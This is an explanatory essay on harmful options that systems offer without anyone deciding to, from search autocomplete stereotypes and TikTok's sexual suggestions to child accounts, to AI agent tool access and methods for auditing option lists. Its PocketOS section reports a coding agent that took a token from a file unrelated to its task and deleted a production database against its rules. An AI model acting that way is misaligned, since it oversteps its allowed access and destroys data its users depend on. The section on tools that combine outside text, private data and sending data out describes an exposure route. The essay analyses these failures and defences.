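Whether a suggestion is harmful can depend on what the user has already typed. Suggesting "commit suicide" to someone who has entered "why do teens" raises a grim subject when they may only be curious about sleep or slang. If they have already typed "why do teens commit s", the same suggestion only saves them a few keystrokes.

In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran a series of experiments in which many people recruited online judged search suggestions. The researchers started from real search logs and varied the fragment the user had typed, what the user might have been looking for, and the list of suggestions shown. This let them separate suggestions that people found problematic in themselves from those that people found problematic only after a particular fragment, both for common searches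 and for data voids.

Suggestions of the second type were common enough to worry the researchers because of how companies train their filters. If labellers see each query in isolation, they will approve one that is harmful only in context, and a filter trained on their labels will tend to approve it too. Showing them the context means much more work. "Why do teens commit suicide" has 27 characters, so it could appear after a user has typed any of 26 shorter strings, and a reviewer might accept it after some of them but not others.

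### YouTube's suggestions about race

In *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) looked at what YouTube's search box suggested about four racial groups in the United States. They took 12 terms for each group, such as "Asian", "Asian people" and "Asian girl", and put each into seven patterns built on words like "is", "can" and "should", which gave 84 opening phrases per group. In July and August 2023, a script typed all the phrases into YouTube without logging in, using a fresh browser window each time. It did this in three rounds a few days apart, through connections in five states. The results differed little by state, with 87% to 97% of those from the other four matching New Jersey's.

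After removing duplicates and suggestions about the colours black and white, the researchers had 241 suggestions: 99 about white people, 95 about Black people, 37 about Asians and 10 about Hispanics. They sorted 217 of the suggestions by subject, watching about ten of the top videos for each to see what it referred to. All six suggestions about hygiene, all four about money and all four about inappropriate behaviour concerned Black people, as did nine of the 11 about aggression. Of the 28 suggestions that involved ethnic humour, 17 were about Asians.

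The suggestions were counted by subject, and some are less hostile than they look. "Black woman can't buy a dress" led to a video that criticises how a shop treats a Black customer. "Every black man should have a latte", which was counted under aggression, was a comedian's joke about looking harmless to the police. "How often should a black man wash his hair" may simply be a question Black men ask. Ha and colleagues reply that a user often has to watch the video to find this out, and that someone who only glances at the search box sees the stereotype.

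The examples also suggest that YouTube bases its suggestions on more than past searches. "White men can't jump" is the title of a 1992 film, and "Black man can't say beginning" led to a clip of a South African president stumbling over a phrase. Ha and colleagues think video content helps shape the suggestions, but YouTube publishes too little for outsiders to confirm this. If they are right, people who upload jokes may be adding to the suggestions without meaning to, much as people did when they filled in their Facebook profiles.

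Only 95 of the 336 opening phrases produced anything relevant. For Hispanics, 77 of 84 drew a blank. The researchers see this as under-representation, and add that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" instead. A filter could have emptied some of the lists too, since a box that suppresses everything looks the same from outside as one with nothing to suggest. (How evenly filters protect different groups is a matter for a later section.)

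### TikTok's suggestions to 13-year-olds

TikTok also suggests searches to people who have not typed anything, under the heading "you may like". In April 2025 researchers at Global Witness, a campaign group, came across sexual suggestions there while working on something else. They told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. In late July and early August they tried again with four new accounts, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. Sexual suggestions still appeared, even though the researchers had registered each account as a 13-year-old's and switched on "restricted mode", which is supposed to keep out sexually suggestive material.

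Global Witness used seven accounts with no search history, on phones it had reset to factory settings. *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, a CNN story by Nicolaci da Costa, reports that sexualised searches came up on three of the accounts the first time the researcher clicked on the search bar. The researcher reached pornography on all seven within a few clicks. Seven accounts are enough to show that this happens but not how often. Even if they were a random sample, three out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

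The American radio station WJBC quoted one of the suggestions, "hardcore pawn clips". Someone may have misspelt "porn" to get past a filter, like the "eediot" in Bing's logs, or the phrase may refer to *Hardcore Pawn*, an American reality series about a pawnshop. Because of that innocent meaning, a filter that examined only the words might well let the phrase through. Checking where the search led, as Hazen and colleagues recommend, would have been a better test.

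The phones were clean, so the suggestions could not have reflected what the user had looked at before, which is the usual explanation. The terms most likely came from what other people on TikTok were searching for or watching, but TikTok's statement to the press did not address this. The company said it had removed content that broke its rules and launched "improvements to our search suggestion feature". It also said it removes nine in ten violating videos before anyone sees them, but that figure does not cover suggested searches.

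By the second round, TikTok had known for months that its search box could suggest terms like these to children, and it had left the suggestion generator running. That doesn't by itself mean that anyone there chose to keep offering these particular terms, which may have been new variations like those that kept appearing on Instagram. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children*, from another campaign, describes a similar test in which new accounts for 13-year-olds received search suggestions promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

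Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to protect children from such material since 25 July 2025, partway through Global Witness's tests. A media lawyer quoted in the group's report called the findings "a clear breach". In May 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, published research in which 53% of secondary-school-age children had come across harmful content on TikTok, compared with 36% on YouTube, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). On 16 July it opened a formal investigation into TikTok, which can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. TikTok said it met the rules, according to The Express Tribune's *UK opens probe into TikTok's child safety measures* (2026).

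The investigation may not settle much about search suggestions. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) doesn't mention them or Global Witness. It covers how TikTok keeps harmful content from children in general, and particularly how the company works out who is a child. TikTok infers age partly from behaviour, and an Ofcom director said this method "is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check", according to *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). Better age checks would have made no difference in Global Witness's test, because the accounts were already registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. Ofcom promised an update for October 2026.

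### Prediction or influence

Google says its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but concedes that people may take them that way. It adds that users can still search for whatever they like. An automated filter tries to block violent, sexual, hateful, disparaging or dangerous predictions. If a prediction that breaks the rules gets through, staff remove it along with close variations.

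The usual objection is that a suggestion influences people whatever the company intends. Someone who types "should I try" and sees "heroin" has been given an idea as well as a prediction. Google seems to accept this in its rules. It bans predictions that could be read as support for or opposition to a politician, or as medically hazardous claims, and it would be odd to ban these if nobody noticed them.

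The size of the effect is much less clear. Ha and colleagues cite a 2018 figure from Google that autocomplete cuts typing by about 25% on average. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, examined 1.6 million Bing queries and found that people clicked much less on suggestions lower down the list. Mitra and colleagues thought this might be because people favour whatever is at the top, but the ranking may also work well enough that the top suggestion is usually what the person wanted. Logs alone can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that shuffled the order could.

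Neither result shows that a suggestion changes what people believe or go on to do. Jhaver writes that repeated exposure to biased suggestions tends to shift attitudes towards the bias, but gives no figure for the shift, and the 20 interviews were not designed to measure one. Suggestions do seem to affect which searches people make, but how far they affect anything else is uncertain.

The defence that a suggestion is only a prediction is reasonable when a user has typed most of a query and the software fills in the rest. The defence is weak for TikTok's "you may like" suggestions, because a supposed 13-year-old with no history had given the software almost nothing to predict from.

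### Follow-up questions from chatbots

Many AI chatbots now suggest questions for the user to ask next, often as buttons below an answer. A language model can write these on the spot from the conversation so far, so there is no list to review beforehand. A search company, by contrast, can read its most frequent queries and block the bad ones before anyone starts typing. A blocklist of whole questions is little use for a chatbot when the wording is new each time. The chatbot's developer can still run a check on each question before displaying it, and that check can use the conversation to help catch suggestions that are harmful only in context.

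Hazen and colleagues mention earlier tools of this type, which offer short replies and sentence endings in email and chat programs. Some of their suggestions misgendered people or made offensive associations, although these systems often had richer and cleaner data than a search log. There are few well-documented public cases of chatbots suggesting harmful follow-up questions. This is weak evidence that the questions are safe, because a harmful one may appear once, to one person, in a private conversation. Ha and colleagues could type the same 84 phrases on different days and get much the same suggestions, but an auditor who repeats a conversation with a chatbot may get different questions each time, and so can only sample what it might offer. Establishing afterwards what a particular user saw requires a screenshot or a company log of both the question and the conversation that produced it.

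## How do AI agents get the power to do damage nobody meant to allow?

A harmful search suggestion does nothing until a person picks it, but an AI agent picks from its own options and acts on its choice immediately unless something stops it. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a calendar sees the result but may never see the list of actions the agent could have taken, which might include deleting the whole calendar.

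### How an agent gets its tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a host, the application it runs in, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host connects to servers that offer tools for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. Hosts and servers usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

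Suppose a calendar server offers tools for listing, creating and deleting events. The host requests the server's tool list, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a date. The host passes this to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the host forwards the call to the server. The server carries it out and returns the result. The model can then call another tool, and a long task can take many calls.

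Shen and colleagues point out that the model relies on free-text tool descriptions, which the Model Context Protocol doesn't check. A server can add notes on how a tool behaves, but the protocol's specification requires hosts to treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to refuse any call. A later section covers who should confirm destructive calls.

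People choose which servers to connect more than which tools to allow. Connecting two systems used to take engineers, who read the documentation and reviewed the security. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) observe in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that users can now do it themselves. Their example is a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system. The manager chose to connect those five systems, but has probably not read through the tools that came with them.

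### Tools that arrive in bulk

Most online services have an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that other programs can send them. Each command has its own address, called an endpoint, and many services publish a machine-readable description of all their endpoints. A converter can read this description and write a tool for every endpoint. The converter is a generator much like the T-shirt script, with the API description as its source data.

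FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers, converts every endpoint into a tool by default, for "maximum compatibility". Its makers recommend this default only for getting started and prototyping, because models perform much better with a well-chosen set of tools. *From REST to MCP* (2025) describes another converter, whose basic version also makes one tool per endpoint. A fuller version repairs errors in the API description, then filters and groups the tools to make them more reliable and easier to use. These are good reasons to remove tools, but a delete command can still remain because users sometimes want to delete things.

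Programmers who use an API look up the few commands they need and ignore the rest. When a converter turns the API into tools for an AI agent, the model gets every command. Whoever wrote the delete command meant it for programmers, and whoever ran the converter meant to make the service available to agents. Perhaps neither considered whether an agent should be able to delete things.

A tool list can also be misleadingly short. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, offers a server with one tool for searching its API and another for running code that calls it. Cloudflare says in *Code Mode* that this cuts the text the model has to read by 99.9%. According to its documentation, an agent can reach more than 2,500 endpoints through these two tools, so a reviewer who read only the tool list would miss nearly all of the options.

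Coding agents usually have a tool that runs any command on the user's computer. What the agent can do depends on which programs are on the machine and which access tokens people have left where the agent can read them.

A server may add tools while it is running, so its list can change even after someone has read it carefully. The server should then notify hosts that have asked to be told, but hosts don't have to ask. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, since a July 2026 revision of the standard, servers can no longer vary their lists from one connection to the next, though they may still vary them with the caller's permissions. Two reviewers with the same permissions should therefore see the same tools if they check at the same time. But if a company approves a server in March and the server adds a tool in April, only the server's author has made any decision about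 the new tool.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider, and the production database held the live data that its customers worked with. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

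The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

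Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The backups also seemed to be gone, and the latest one Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

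Crane and Cooper got in touch on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and said it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

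When Crane asked the agent why it did this, it answered that it had broken a rule against destructive actions and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Models write such explanations after they act, so the explanations are weak evidence of what led to the action. But it is plausible that the agent guessed, because the request identified the volume only by a string of characters and didn't show whether the data were live.

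### What the token allowed

Crane's main complaint was that Railway had given no warning of what the token could do. According to Crane, PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone there had known that a token for domains could also delete production data. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", meaning that whoever holds one has unlimited control.

Railway replied the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens had existed all along and that PocketOS had the broadest type. But Abdelwahab conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. According to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, people get the broadest token by selecting "No workspace". If the screen was the same in April, a customer in a hurry could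 easily have thought that option gave less access.

The two accounts mostly fit together. Crane was wrong that no token could be limited to one environment. But Railway's tokens limit only where the holder can act, not what they can do there, and this matters more than either account suggests. The table assumes, as the documentation implies, that each type of token permits every action within its scope.

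| Type of token | Where it works | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account (the type PocketOS had) | everything its owner can reach | no |
| Workspace | one workspace | no, if the domains and the database shared a workspace |
| Project | one environment of one project | only if that environment was not production |
| Limited to domain changes | domains only | yes, but Railway did not offer one |

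A company's public web domains normally belong to its production environment, so PocketOS could have chosen the narrowest suitable token and still left the database exposed. In August 2026, a forum user named dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. Railway does offer three levels of access to apps that a customer authorises by logging in, the lowest of which is called "viewer".

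When someone deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, Railway already waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the customer could undo the deletion in the meantime. The API had no such delay. Abdelwahab explained that the API had always run whatever an authenticated caller asked for, and that automated scripts relied on this. That is a fair reason not to ask for confirmation, which a script can't give, but it doesn't justify deleting the data immediately, since most scripts would never notice a delay.

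Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API within days (*Changelog #0288*), so the obstacle was probably not technical. Somebody had decided to protect people who clicked a button. Nothing Railway has published indicates that anyone decided to leave API callers unprotected, and most likely the question never came up.

According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

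Abdelwahab recommended that agents use Railway's own MCP server, which limits what they can do through it to a fixed set of tools. The PocketOS agent did not use that server, and an agent that can run commands and read a stored token can still send requests straight to the API. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

PocketOS created a token for managing domains, and Railway decided that tokens of this type could do anything in the account. Nobody decided that whoever held the token should be able to destroy PocketOS's database, or that the agent should have the token.

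### Google's map keys

A credential can also gain powers after someone issues it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A shop that wanted a Google map on its website pasted a key into the page's code, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key to identify which project to bill, and the advice made sense as long as the key could do little else.

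Later Google launched Gemini, its family of language models, and let developers use it with the same kind of key. In February 2026 Leon described the problem this caused in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials. Once someone enabled Gemini in a project, the project's existing keys could start to work for Gemini too, and Google didn't warn the owner. Even a map key that a developer had published years before could be affected. Anyone who found the key could then get at files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or run up charges on the owner's account.

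Truffle Security scanned an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, so whoever published it cannot have meant it to give access to Gemini. The count doesn't show how many of the projects had private files to expose, and it leaves out keys on pages the archive missed.

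Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google classed it as intended behaviour. Google reclassified it as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers had sent examples from Google's own websites, and by 12 December had begun to block exposed keys from Gemini.

Google's first answer is defensible in a narrow sense, because the system followed a rule that someone had presumably chosen. Under that rule, a key without restrictions works for every service enabled in its project, and new keys had no restrictions by default. But once the rule covered Gemini, keys that Google had told people to publish needed to be kept secret. The screen for creating a key warned about unauthorised use, but that didn't help people who had created map keys before Gemini existed.

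The developer who published the key wanted to show visitors a map. The colleague who enabled Gemini, perhaps years later, may have wanted to try out a prototype. Neither decided to let the website's visitors use the company's Gemini account. Someone needed to decide whether old keys should work for the new service. Google could have done so when it launched the Gemini API, or asked each customer who enabled it.

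According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026. Google also planned to stop accepting standard keys for Gemini by September and replace them with a new type that works only for Gemini by default. In their own posts and messages, developers had reported large bills after strangers used their keys, including one for $82,000 in 48 hours.

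### Ninety tools make 4,005 pairs

A single command did the damage at PocketOS, but tools that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, like the words "hit" and "her" on the T-shirts. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,360 MCP servers from public directories. The servers offered 12,230 tools, or about nine each, so an agent connected to ten average servers would have about 90.

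Among *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 90 tools form 4,005 pairs. The survey's reviewers took an average of 21 seconds to check what a single tool could do. The table uses the same rate for pairs, which is optimistic.

| Servers | Tools | Pairs | Sets of three | Time to review every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36 | 84 | 13 minutes |
| 5 | 45 | 990 | 14,190 | 6 hours |
| 10 | 90 | 4,005 | 117,480 | 23 hours |
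| 20 | 180 | 16,110 | 955,860 | 94 hours |

At this rate, reading 90 tools one by one takes about half an hour, but reviewing every set of three would take 685 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work. An eleventh server would add nine tools but 846 pairs. Server authors can't review these combinations because they don't know which other servers a user will connect. Users could in principle, but probably no one would spend 23 hours reviewing pairs before using an agent for a task like sorting email.

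Zhao and colleagues looked for three capabilities that together can expose private information: taking in text from outside, reading private data and sending data out. Judging by their descriptions, 5,666 tools seemed to have at least one. The researchers then ran the tools and confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools studied, on 370 servers. Of these, 1,043 had only one capability, 17 had two and 2 had all three. Someone who checked each tool separately for all three capabilities would therefore have flagged only two.

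The 8.7% includes tools that fetch web pages or read files, which people install for those very purposes, so it does not mean that one tool in twelve is dangerous. The figure may understate how common these capabilities are. Some of the other 4,604 suspected tools may have failed the test only because they depend on outside services, and the survey covered only servers that run directly from a downloaded package.

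A random sample of 90 tools from the survey would include, on average, between three and four that take in outside text, three that read private data, and one or two that send data out. Users don't choose tools at random, but many would end up with all three capabilities without meaning to combine them.

Checking for this particular problem takes less work than checking every pair. Someone can label each of the 90 tools with its capabilities in half an hour, and then easily see whether all three are present. (The next section covers scanners that automate such checks.) But labelling, like a blocklist, finds only what somebody already knew to look for.

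### Careless users and a misjudging model

Many people drew the simpler lesson from PocketOS that agents should be kept away from production systems. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. On this view, the problem was a person's choice to give an unreliable agent a powerful tool, not the option list.

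In some incidents, a person chose to give the agent the access that let it do damage, even if nobody wanted the result. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season after someone gave it access to the production server. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, was working in staging, and by Crane's account nobody at the company knew that a token in one of its files gave access to production data. PocketOS was still careless in ordinary ways. It left that long-lived token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway.

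The model's judgement was also poor. Crane wrote that the agent broke both the project's own rules and instructions consistent with those that Cursor builds in. Errico and two colleagues call an agent that does harm while trying to be useful "the helpful agent as inadvertent adversary". All three work for security or agent software companies, which stand to gain from this worry, but their description largely fits what happened at PocketOS. PocketOS also had a problem that they class separately as misconfiguration, in which an operator exposes a capability by mistake.

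Any one of several changes would have saved the database. The agent could have stopped to ask, PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere, or Railway could have offered a token that worked only for domains. With the 48-hour delay, the deletion would have been just a nuisance. Arguing about which missing safeguard was the real cause is therefore not very useful, but the safeguards differ in how much else they prevent. A more careful model reduces the risk from agents, while a limited token or a delay also protects against a faulty script or an employee's typing mistake.

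The objection also doesn't explain the Google case, in which no model misjudged anything and the developers had followed Google's instructions. Customer carelessness doesn't explain the October 2026 security breach at Railway either. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal system accepted a credential that Railway had intended only for completing software builds.

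Abdelwahab wrote that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the API treats them the same, and that an agent often doesn't. This is partly a criticism of the model, but it is also a criticism of the API, which was safe only if callers used it carefully. Relying on that was reasonable when the callers were engineers, or scripts that engineers had written and tested. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

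A company that invites agents to use its service has good reason to review its existing commands and decide which ones an agent should be able to run. According to Crane, Railway was promoting its MCP server to users of AI coding tools on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Railway added the delay to its API the following week.

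## How can an organisation find harmful options it does not know it offers?

Railway reconsidered its delete command after an agent used it to wipe a customer's database, and Facebook's staff read through its profile terms after reporters used them to buy ads. Both companies could have looked for these options earlier, because they ran the systems that offered them. An organisation can look for harmful options in several ways, but each misses some of them.

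### Reading the whole list, or a sample of it

The simplest method is to export the option list and read it. At two seconds an entry, one person can read 50,000 short entries in 28 hours, less than a working week. A full export includes entries that nobody uses, which most other methods miss. But the reader sees each entry alone, and may overlook harm that comes from combining it with another option or with what the user has already typed.

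An export can also be incomplete, as ProPublica's 2016 download of Facebook's categories may have been. A company can test its export by using the product as a customer would and checking that every option offered is in the export. For an AI agent, the export has to include every command the agent can run, not just the tools on its list.

An organisation can use a language model to screen the options its system offers. Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, had a version of GPT-4 score 9,057 search suggestions on American political topics from 0 (unbiased) to 100. It flagged 1,729 of them, or 19.1%. The share was high partly because the topics were controversial and the instructions broad (one test was whether a child could read the suggestion). The model was poor at fine distinctions and gave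 81% of the suggestions a score between 0 and 10, so the researchers had it compare the flagged suggestions in pairs and built a ranking from the results. They agreed with the ranking overall but did not compare it with human judgements of the same suggestions. A company could use such a ranking to decide what its staff read first, but it would still need to know which harmful suggestions the model had failed to flag.

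Random sampling can help find unknown harmful options, including in lists too long to read. If staff draw 3,000 options at random from a list of 50,000 and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the list could still hold about 50 harmful options. The 95% means that if the true share were above the bound, a sample of this size would contain no harmful options less than one time in 20.

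If none of *n* draws is harmful, the exact upper bound *p* on the rate of harmful options solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out this calculation for medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For 3,000 draws, the exact bound is 0.0998%, and the shortcut of three divided by *n* gives 0.1%.

The result also follows from the chance that the sample misses every harmful option. The sample contains 6% of the list, so it has a 94% chance of missing any particular one.

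| Harmful options among the 50,000 | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 50 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

ProPublica's ads used six hateful groups. If those had been the only ones on a list of this size, a sample of 3,000 would probably have missed them all. Staff would need to sample about 22,500 options to lower the upper bound to five harmful ones, and 47,500 to rule out even one with 95% confidence. The larger sample is nearly the whole list, so staff may as well read all of it.

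The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful option they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns that finding no cases does not prove there is no harm, and advises asking how thorough the search was. If reviewers notice only 80% of the harmful options they see, 3,000 draws count as about 2,400, and the upper bound rises from 50 to about 62. A larger sample does not help if a reviewer has never heard of Skrewdriver, because that reviewer will pass it every time.

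### Following what people use and report

Many organisations begin by reviewing the most popular options, which is sensible if the harm depends on how many people see them. Words and search queries roughly follow a pattern in which the tenth most popular is used a tenth as often as the most popular, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. If the options follow the same pattern, reviewing the top 1,000 of 50,000 covers about two-thirds of all use.

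The other 49,000 options remain unread, including all the rarely used ones. Reading further down the ranking covers less and less use. Under the same assumption, the next 1,000 options account for only about 6%. A reviewer who stops when the added coverage gets small will never reach a category with two members. Facebook said it missed its hateful terms because people rarely used them, which is what one would expect if a company looks mainly at popular options.

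Popularity is an even worse guide when a single use can do serious damage. Railway's customers presumably delete volumes far less often than they look up settings, but PocketOS lost its database to one request. A better plan is to read every popular option, a random sample of the rest, and every option that can destroy something, however rarely it is used.

User reports also depend on use, since nobody can report an option they have not seen. But they come from people who know things the staff don't, such as what a phrase means in their town or that the "serial killer" in a suggestion is their neighbour. They can also cover options that exist only briefly or for one person, such as a chatbot's follow-up question.

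An organisation can learn of a harmful option from its users only if they notice the harm, object to it and find somewhere to say so. An advertiser who wants to reach anti-Semites has no reason to complain that Facebook lets them. The search engine users whom Jhaver interviewed wanted regular updates on their reports and an explanation of the outcome, and people who get neither may not report again. A company that counts only what arrives through its reporting form would also miss complaints made elsewhere. When TikTok suggested sexual searches to Global Witness's child accounts, other users were already asking about such suggestions in public comments. One wrote "what's wrong with this app?", according to the BBC.

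With AI agents there may be nobody to make a report until the damage is done, since users seldom see the tool list.

### Hostile testing, and estimating what two teams missed

Hostile testers look for harmful options on purpose. In an early example, Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing* automatically sent hundreds of queries about sex and violence to the two search engines to see what their filters let through. This method finds harmful options quickly because it concentrates on the places where they are likely to be. However, it tends to miss what the testers don't think of, which is how Slate could find hateful Facebook categories that ProPublica had not.

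The number of harmful options that testers find doesn't by itself indicate how many remain. Forty could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. A second team, working independently on the same list, makes an estimate possible. Suppose one team finds 40 harmful options, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the harmful options, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

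40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different options, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the method to software engineering applied it to 13 review sessions, but could not check their estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

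The estimate is too low when the same options are easy for both teams to find. For example, a list might have 100 harmful options, of which 50 contain a well-known slur and 50 use obscure code words. If each team finds 80% of the slurs and 10% of the code words, each team finds 45 options. On average, they have 32 slurs and half a code word in common, so the formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The teams have found 57 or 58 options between them and would conclude that they had nearly finished, although more than 40 remain.

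False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 10 of the second team's 30 finds in the original example were harmless, the estimate should have been 40 × 20 / 12, or 67. The teams therefore need to agree on what counts as harmful before they compare lists.

Shared blind spots can make an estimate badly wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to a related problem, counting an AI agent's actions that are missing from its logs. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of 316 to 353 actions in total while shutting down and restarting the software that delivered two of the logs, so both logs lost records in the same outages. An estimate from those two logs was too low by 54 actions on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

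Theodoro got much better results by comparing the logs with a different type of evidence, the state in which the agent had left the data. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting another 23 that had technical faults, mostly in timing. Nothing in the bad estimates showed that they were wrong, so an organisation has to judge from how the reviews were done whether they are independent enough. Two people who search with the same list of slurs will find nearly the same entries, so their overlap is less informative than the overlap between a keyword search and a person who reads random entries.

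### Outside investigators and recursive querying

Outsiders often find what a company's own staff have missed, partly because they have different starting points, such as a tip or research on another subject. But they usually publish only a handful of examples, and a company can delete those without looking for more. When AlgorithmWatch confronted companies with bad suggestions for *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, one replied that it had "taken actions on those flagged" and was checking that they had worked. Sexual suggestions reappeared on TikTok after the company said it had dealt with the first ones. A company that receives such a report should treat the examples as a sample and search for others like them.

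Outsiders can't export a search engine's suggestions, and a single query shows them about ten. In 2019 Ronald Robertson and three colleagues described a way to collect many more, which they called recursive algorithm interrogation. A script submits a starting query and records the suggestions. It then submits each suggestion as a new query, records the results, and repeats this for a chosen number of rounds. If every query returned ten new suggestions, four rounds would produce 11,110. In practice, many suggestions are repeats or produce no further suggestions.

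Robertson's software, *suggests* (published under the name gitronald), works with Google and Bing. It pauses for about a second between queries because search engines block anyone who sends them much faster. In the example on its web page, a crawl that started from "abortion" ran for almost 14 minutes and reached the cast of an anti-abortion film.

Robertson's team used the method to compare the two search engines. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) adapted it to look for bias in Google's suggestions about 55 German politicians. Haak and Schaer entered each name both alone and followed by each letter from a to z, which raised the maximum number of first-round suggestions for each politician from 10 to 270. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 8,899 different suggestions. The number per politician averaged 307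 and ranged from 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, the premier of Bremen, to 800 for Olaf Scholz, then the chancellor.

A crawl can also collect suggestions unrelated to its subject. The name of a minister, "Volker Wissing", led to "wissing", which is also a place name, so the researchers cut off branches that no longer contained the politician's name. They dropped the former minister Gerd Müller because most of the suggestions were about a more famous footballer with the same name.

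A newer project has used the a-to-z method to collect some 47,000 different Google and Bing suggestions about 352 American politicians, and language models to label them. Bruns (2025), in *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*, summarised a conference talk about it by Haak. Biased suggestions tended to appear lower in the list on both search engines. If that is true of harmful suggestions in general, someone who checks only the top few will underestimate how common they are. The labels changed slightly with the version of the language model, but the overall patterns did not.

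Recursive querying finds only what is connected to the starting words, so a crawl that begins with "teachers" may never reach the people of a small island. The results aren't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. They also go out of date. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), a study of stereotypes that used suggestions collected from three search engines between January and May 2021, cautions that the same procedure might give different results later because the engines keep changing.

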